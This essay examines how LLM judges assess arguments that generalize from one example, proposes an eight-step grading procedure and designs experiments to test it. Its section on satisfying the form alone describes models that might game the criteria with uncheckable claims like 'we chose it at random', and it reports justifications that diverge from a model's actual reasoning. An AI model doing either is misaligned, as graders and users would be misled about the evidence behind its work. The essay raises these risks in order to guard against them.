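Asking model judges about logic separately from persuasiveness should help them notice when an argument generalizes too far from one example. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had twelve open-weight models compare pairs of arguments on their logic, their rhetoric and their contribution to the discussion. They then ranked the arguments separately on each using a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each argument a strength, so that one with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.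 A story about one school could then raise an argument's rank for rhetoric while lowering its rank for logic.

The models' verdicts changed in fewer than 7.75% of cases when Ocampo and colleagues repeated the test, but a judge that always overlooks unrepresentative examples would also be consistent. Some models that agreed with people about equally often agreed only weakly with each other, so they were making different mistakes. A judge's overall agreement with people therefore doesn't establish that it notices any particular fault.

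### Anecdotes against statistics

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how model judges weigh an anecdote against statistics, or results on whether the leading models of late 2026 name, resist or mark down hasty generalizations specifically. Those models reason much better than most of those described here, and would probably name the fault in the phone-ban argument if asked. It is less clear that they would lower its mark without being asked, since that also depends on how much weight they give the fault.

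The closest evidence comes from law. *Judge AI* (2026) reports experiments in which models decided court cases that earlier researchers had given to professional judges and law students. Some versions of a case included legally irrelevant details that made one side more sympathetic. These details influenced the professional judges, but not the students or the models. Model judges may therefore be less swayed than people by a touching story. But sympathy was legally irrelevant in these cases, so a judge could ignore it. One school's story is relevant to whether phone bans work, so a grader has to give it some weight, but not too much.

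Tests of other biases show how an experimenter could measure whether anecdotes influence a model judge. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers to a question. They labeled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates, changing nothing else. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% of the time when it had the older one. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its explanations. An experimenter should therefore compare a judge's verdicts with and without the anecdote, and not rely on its explanations.

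For hasty generalization, swapping statistics for an anecdote isn't enough. If the mark drops, the judge may have noticed that the conclusion is now too strong, or it may just dislike anecdotes. The experimenter also has to vary the strength of the conclusion, which gives four versions of each essay. The marks below are invented to show what a good judge might do:

| Conclusion | Evidence from a large random sample of schools | Evidence from one school |
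|---|---|---|
| Phone bans raise results at most schools | 8 | 4 |
| Phone bans may help at some schools | 8 | 7 |

This judge takes off one point for the anecdote when the conclusion is cautious and four when it is strong, so the penalty for generalizing too far is three points. A judge that gave both one-school essays a 5 would be penalizing anecdotes regardless of the conclusion. If it gave both an 8, it would be ignoring the quality of the evidence.

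After recording the marks, the experimenter could show each essay to the same judge in a new conversation and ask what is wrong with the reasoning. Clearer grading instructions might be enough if the judge names the problem but hadn't lowered the mark for it, but they won't help much if it can't name the problem. The experiment would need only 800 marks, with forty topics, four versions of each, and five gradings per version.

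## Criteria for judging an argument from example

A judge that overlooks weak generalizations may need only better instructions. Walton's five critical questions are a reasonable basis for those instructions, but they leave out how the arguer chose the case and what happened in other cases. The procedure below adds questions about both and puts all the questions in order. It is new and untested, although most of its steps come from earlier work.

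### Eight steps and four verdicts

1. What role does the example play? It may be evidence, an illustration, proof that something is possible, or a counterexample. The distinction between evidence and illustration comes from Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, and Govier discusses the other two uses. Deleting the example helps to tell evidence from illustration, and *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* gives model judges a similar test, in which an argument's main move is the one without which the passage "no longer establishes its claim".
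2. What exactly does the conclusion claim, and about whom? Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, reword Walton's question about the strength of the generalization to ask how widely it applies. If the conclusion states no quantity, the judge should assume that readers will take it to cover nearly all cases.
3. Is the case real, and does the arguer describe it correctly? This is Walton's first question. If the arguer says that one thing caused another, it also includes Walton and Gordon's questions about causes.
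4. How did the arguer choose the case? This comes from the calculations about selection effects.
5. How much do members of the kind vary in the property at issue? This comes from Nisbett and colleagues. Norton would add that the answer has to be a fact about the subject, such as the uniformity of elements.
6. Is the case typical in the ways that matter? This combines Walton's questions about typicality and special circumstances.
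7. What other support does the text give? Govier's news story about inflation is the model here.
8. Does the arguer consider contrary cases? This is the counterpart of a question in the scheme for expert opinion. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, also include "significant counterexamples" in their questions for arguments from example.

A judge can often stop before applying every criterion. One real case that fits is enough to show that something is possible or to refute a claim about all cases. If the case is invented, the judge can ignore it and go straight to the other support. The question of how the case was chosen comes before the question of whether it is typical, because an advocate who has searched forty schools can easily pick one that looks typical.

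The judge then gives one of four verdicts:

- Supported as stated: the case, together with any other support, makes the conclusion at least probable.
- Supported if narrowed: the conclusion goes too far, but the case supports a weaker one that still helps to answer the original question. The judge has to write out the weaker conclusion.
- Illustration only: the claim has adequate support elsewhere in the text, and the example just makes it easier to understand.
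- Unsupported: the text gives little or no reason to accept even a useful weaker conclusion.

Any true story supports some conclusion, so a narrowed conclusion also has to be useful. "One school banned phones and its results rose" follows from the phone-ban story only because it repeats it. All four verdicts are about the argument, so a claim that the argument doesn't support may still be true.

### Four worked arguments

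A model might write any of these:

- "A secondary school banned phones last year, and its exam results rose. Phone bans raise results."
- "A pure sample of bismuth melted at 271°C. Bismuth melts at 271°C."
- "A man with a heavy cold took a herbal syrup, and ten days later he was well. The syrup cures colds."
- "Critics say that no city can make its buses free without cutting routes. One city made its buses free five years ago and still runs every route. So a city can do it."

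Suppose that the judge has confirmed the reported events and that the texts contain nothing else.

| Step | Phone ban | Bismuth | Cold | Free buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Counterexample and proof of possibility |
| Conclusion | Nearly all schools, as readers will take it | All pure samples | Nearly all colds, as readers will take it | At least one city |
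| Real and correctly described | Yes, but the ban may not have caused the rise | Yes, if the thermometer is accurate | Yes, but the syrup may not have caused the recovery | Yes |
| How chosen | Unknown, perhaps for its results | Makes no difference | Unknown, perhaps because he recovered | Makes no difference |
| Variability | Large | Almost none | Large | Makes no difference |
| Typical | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Need not be |
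| Other support | None | Known uniformity of elements | None | None needed |
| Contrary cases | Not considered | None known | Not considered | Could not refute the conclusion |
| Verdict | Supported if narrowed | Supported as stated | Unsupported | Supported as stated |

The phone-ban story does support a weaker conclusion: "Results rose at one school after it banned phones, so a ban may help at some similar schools." This is compatible with the American research that found an average effect close to zero, since some schools could gain while others lose. The original conclusion is incompatible with that research if readers take it to cover nearly all schools. If the text had also cited a large random sample in which results rose more at schools with bans than at similar schools without them, the single school would only illustrate the conclusion, and the judge would assess the sample instead.

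In the bismuth argument, the samples hardly vary, but thermometers do. If the thermometer used reads two degrees too high, testing twenty more samples with it would repeat the error, whereas a second thermometer might expose it. The argument also omits the premise that elements are uniform. A judge who is unsure whether they are should look it up before marking the argument down.

The argument about the cold is the weakest. Suppose nine colds in ten clear up within ten days without treatment. A perfect syrup would raise this to ten in ten, so one recovery favours a perfect syrup over a useless one by only 1.11 to 1 (1 / 0.9). A judge who started at even odds should be about 53% confident that the syrup is perfect. The case supports only a conclusion like "He recovered within ten days while taking the syrup, as most people do without it." That leaves open whether the syrup works, so the verdict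 is "unsupported".

The phone-ban argument is only somewhat better, because results often rise without a ban. Careful judges could disagree about whether one rise is enough to support the narrowed conclusion.

The bus argument is sound because the critics made a claim about every city. The critics could still question the description, for example if the city kept all its routes but halved the number of buses. A model could also spoil the argument by concluding "Any city can do it", since this city may have had unusual funding. The judge would then narrow the conclusion to "Some cities can do it".

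### Whether people agree on what is enough

One case is enough in the bus argument because of the word "can", which people often overlook. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, tested whether people agree on when an argument has enough support. They treated each main paragraph of 402 essays as one argument, for a total of 1,029. In one paragraph, the writer concluded that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries people visit, citing only damage to the Great Barrier Reef. Stab and Gurevych count this argument as insufficiently supported because it generalizes from a single sample.

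After training, three annotators independently labelled 433 of the arguments as sufficient or insufficient. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 91% of the time on average. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the students who looked for stories in online posts. In the complete set of essays, 34% of the arguments had insufficient support.

Many of the disagreements were about claims with words such as "can". One writer claimed that watching too much television "can have a negative effect on communication abilities", because children often watch cartoons instead of meeting their classmates. Stab and Gurevych think that annotators were too quick to call such arguments insufficient, since one specific example is enough to support a claim about what can happen. They are right about the claim, but the writer gives no specific example, only another unsupported generalization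 about what children "often" do. A judge following the eight steps would notice the "can" when examining the conclusion, and the lack of a specific child when asking whether the case is real.

The annotators also disagreed about vague quantities. Whether jobs, bars and cinemas are enough to show that big cities provide "many opportunities" depends on how many count as "many". They disagreed about long arguments too, mainly because one annotator was more willing than the others to accept arguments with many premises. Judges might avoid some of these disagreements if they wrote down what the conclusion claims before looking at its support.

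Two annotators also judged whether the premises of 100 arguments were relevant and acceptable, where "acceptable" meant a fact or undisputed common knowledge. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability. The scores are low partly because few premises were bad. If each annotator rejected 14% of premises at random, the two would agree 76% of the time, so a score of 0.26 would correspond to agreeing about 82% of the time. Still, the low agreement suggests that judges should look up the facts of a case and not rely on how plausible it sounds.

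### Whether models can apply criteria

Recent models can apply criteria of this kind fairly consistently. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models respond to 200 moral dilemmas and defend their verdicts. A model judge identified each argument's scheme (argument from example was one of the thirteen main options) and adapted Walton's critical questions to the dilemma. Each of the nine models then answered the questions about its own arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers on Govier's standards of acceptable premises, relevant premises and sufficient grounds.

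The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and most failures were about sufficiency. But models can miss the same flaws, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. The most common arguments also reasoned from values to actions, not from examples to general claims.

Models can also grade partial support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge decided whether quotations supported clinical claims fully, partially or not at all. Its agreement with two other model judges was 0.79 and 0.65. "Partially supported" resembles "supported if narrowed", since one common fault was a quotation that supported only part of the claim. But that judge was given both the claim and the quotations, whereas the phone-ban argument is harder to judge because its main fault is leaving out other schools.

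### Choosing the right question

Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tested whether models can come up with critical questions themselves. They started with political debates, including those of the 2016 US presidential campaign, where argument from example was the most common scheme. They compared questions based on Walton's lists with 495 questions written by two small models. Only 28% of the models' questions were relevant to the debate and could weaken one of its arguments. Only 3% of these asked about exceptions, compared with 18% of the questions based on Walton's lists, although exceptions matter a great deal when someone generalizes from one case.

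Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) built a larger benchmark in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about 220 passages, counting a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The annotators' agreement was only 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines. Eleven models then wrote questions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful ones about 57% of the time. This is probably an underestimate, because questions that matched none of the labelled ones counted as failures.

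Models were much worse at recognizing useful questions. Without human-labelled questions for comparison, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that found a similar weakness. Thirteen teams built systems to write three questions about each of 34 passages. The winning system, by Favero and colleagues, used GPT-4o to write eight questions and pick the best three, and 67.6% of its picks were useful. When Favero's team tested smaller models the same way, 59.3% of the picks were useful, compared with 55.9% for random selection and 93.5% for perfect selection. The smaller models had nearly always written enough useful questions but were only slightly better than chance at picking them.

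Current models would probably do better. Even so, it seems safer to make a judge answer every question in the procedure than to let it pick a few. Three of the four best teams gave their models information about argumentation schemes, but some teams found that this made the questions rigid and repetitive. That matters less for a judge, which has to apply the same questions to every text.

### Learning the questions by answering them

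People might learn to use such questions by having to answer them. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people about fallacies by questioning them. If a student defended the phone-ban argument, LFTutor would first ask for any missing evidence, then for the assumption that connects this school with others. It would argue against her only once her argument was complete.

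Twenty people debated with LFTutor and with a simpler chatbot tutor for five to ten rounds each. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the simpler tutor. The evaluation relied on such ratings and did not test whether participants could find a fallacy in a new text, so LFTutor may be more satisfying to use but no more effective. The evidence is slightly better for an earlier chatbot that Elena Musi and colleagues described in 2023, which exposed users to critical questions about news. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that its users generally became better at identifying fallacious arguments.

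### Penalizing harmless illustrations

One objection to the criteria is that judges who look for weak generalizations may start to mark down every example. A small neural network that Stab and Gurevych trained on their essays had this tendency. It labelled 84% of arguments correctly, while calling every argument sufficient would have been correct for 66%. But it consistently misjudged 41 sufficient arguments, and 35 of these contained examples. Most of the 35 had enough support without the example or used it to clarify another premise. The tendency had some basis, since no word in the essays was more informative than "example" about whether an argument was sufficient.

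Asking about the example's role first should prevent many such mistakes, but judges can't always trust what writers say about their own examples. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how a child could persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. It suggested strategies without asking how old the child was or why they wanted the phone. Musi and colleagues say they don't claim this example generalizes across all language models, yet they conclude from it and a similar query that systems like ChatGPT "fail to help users exercise critical thinking".

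Without the two queries, that conclusion loses its most direct support, although the paper cites other research on models' weaknesses. So the queries are evidence as well as illustration. They support a narrower conclusion, that ChatGPT can help a user persuade someone without encouraging the user to think critically. That conclusion would still give designers a reason to find out how often this happens.

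### Favouring people with statistics

The criteria could also favour governments and companies, which can pay for surveys, over people who know only what happened to them. This is partly justified, because a good sample is better evidence about most schools than one pupil's story. But a single pupil who needs her phone to translate lessons can refute the claim that a ban harms nobody. The same steps also apply to statistics. A judge should ask who was in the sample and how the arguer chose the figure, and should give an invented percentage no more weight than an invented example.

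The number of sources shouldn't decide the matter either. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes instructions telling a model judge not to settle conflicts by counting papers, because one high-quality paper can outweigh several weaker ones. Similarly, one case of a rash that returns when the patient restarts a drug is better evidence that the drug caused it than ten testimonials are that a herbal syrup works.

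Some unfairness remains. If nobody has surveyed pupils who are learning English, an advocate for them can make only a cautious claim, while her opponent can confidently cite an average for all pupils. Judges should therefore check whether that average is evidence about the group in dispute.

### Satisfying the form alone

Models trained to meet the criteria might learn to sound careful without offering better evidence. *TRACE* (2026) scores arguments partly by the share of applicable critical questions they answer. If a judge checked only whether the argument included an answer, a model could raise the phone-ban argument's score by adding "This is a typical school, and we chose it at random." Models already use formulas in the related task of writing critical questions. In the 2025 benchmark for that task, half of the questions written by two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such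 as asking what evidence the speaker provides.

Even a good answer may not reveal why a model reached its conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models produced before their verdicts with the justifications they gave afterwards. For every model they compared, the reasoning and the justification followed different argumentation schemes in at least 20% of the dilemmas.

Judges should therefore give no credit for assurances that they can't check. Developers have an advantage over newspaper readers because they can log a model's searches. If the log lists forty schools and the essay mentions one, the judge can see that the model left out the others. But the log won't help if the model remembered the school from its training text, and the judge would then have to treat how the model chose it as unknown.

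A model could also learn to write conclusions so cautious that no evidence could count against them. Judges would give "Phone bans may help at some schools" the verdict "supported as stated" even if the text cited excellent evidence that the bans help at most schools. None of the four verdicts covers this fault, so judges should also note when the evidence supports a stronger conclusion than the text draws.

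### How to test the criteria

Researchers could show judges the same claims with different kinds of support. They would need about forty claims, because a result from one claim might not hold for others. Half the claims would be true and half false, and specialists would be able to tell which but most readers wouldn't. Each claim would appear in three versions of similar length and style, supported by one vivid case, by representative data or by nothing. Accurate data would contradict the false claims, so the researchers would have to invent data for those and tell the judges afterwards.

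Both people and models would judge the arguments. Some would be given the criteria, some no instructions, and some only advice to read sceptically. The last group is necessary because any warning might make judges harsher. All judges would estimate how likely the claim is to be true before and after reading the text, then rate the argument out of ten. Human judges should see only one version of each claim.

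The most important measure is the difference between the marks for representative data and for one vivid case. These invented marks show how it could distinguish better judgment from general harshness:

| Judges | Representative data | One vivid case | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the criteria | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| With the criteria, if they work | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| With the criteria, if they only make judges harsher | 6 | 5 | 1 |

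If the criteria work, the difference grows from one point to four. If they only make judges harsher, every mark falls by two points and the difference stays at one point.

Judges should give true and false claims similar marks when the support is of the same kind, because they are marking the argument. If they mark the true ones higher, they may be relying on what they already know about the topic. The researchers should also count how many judges accept a false claim after reading one vivid case. If the criteria reduced the share who accept it from 60% to 45%, a comparison with about 170 judges in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

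Like a test of naming fallacies, this test needs sound arguments that rest on a single case, and a good statistic accompanied by an illustration. Finally, a model should rewrite the texts that contain one vivid case so that they satisfy the criteria without any added evidence, and new judges should mark the results.

The clearest evidence against the criteria would be if judges who use them accept just as many false claims because of one vivid case as judges who don't. It would also count against the criteria if judges who use them give the sound arguments lower marks. If the advice to read sceptically worked equally well, the eight steps would be a waste of effort. If judges gave the rewritten texts much higher marks than the originals, people could still use the criteria to read a newspaper column, but developers shouldn't use them to train models.
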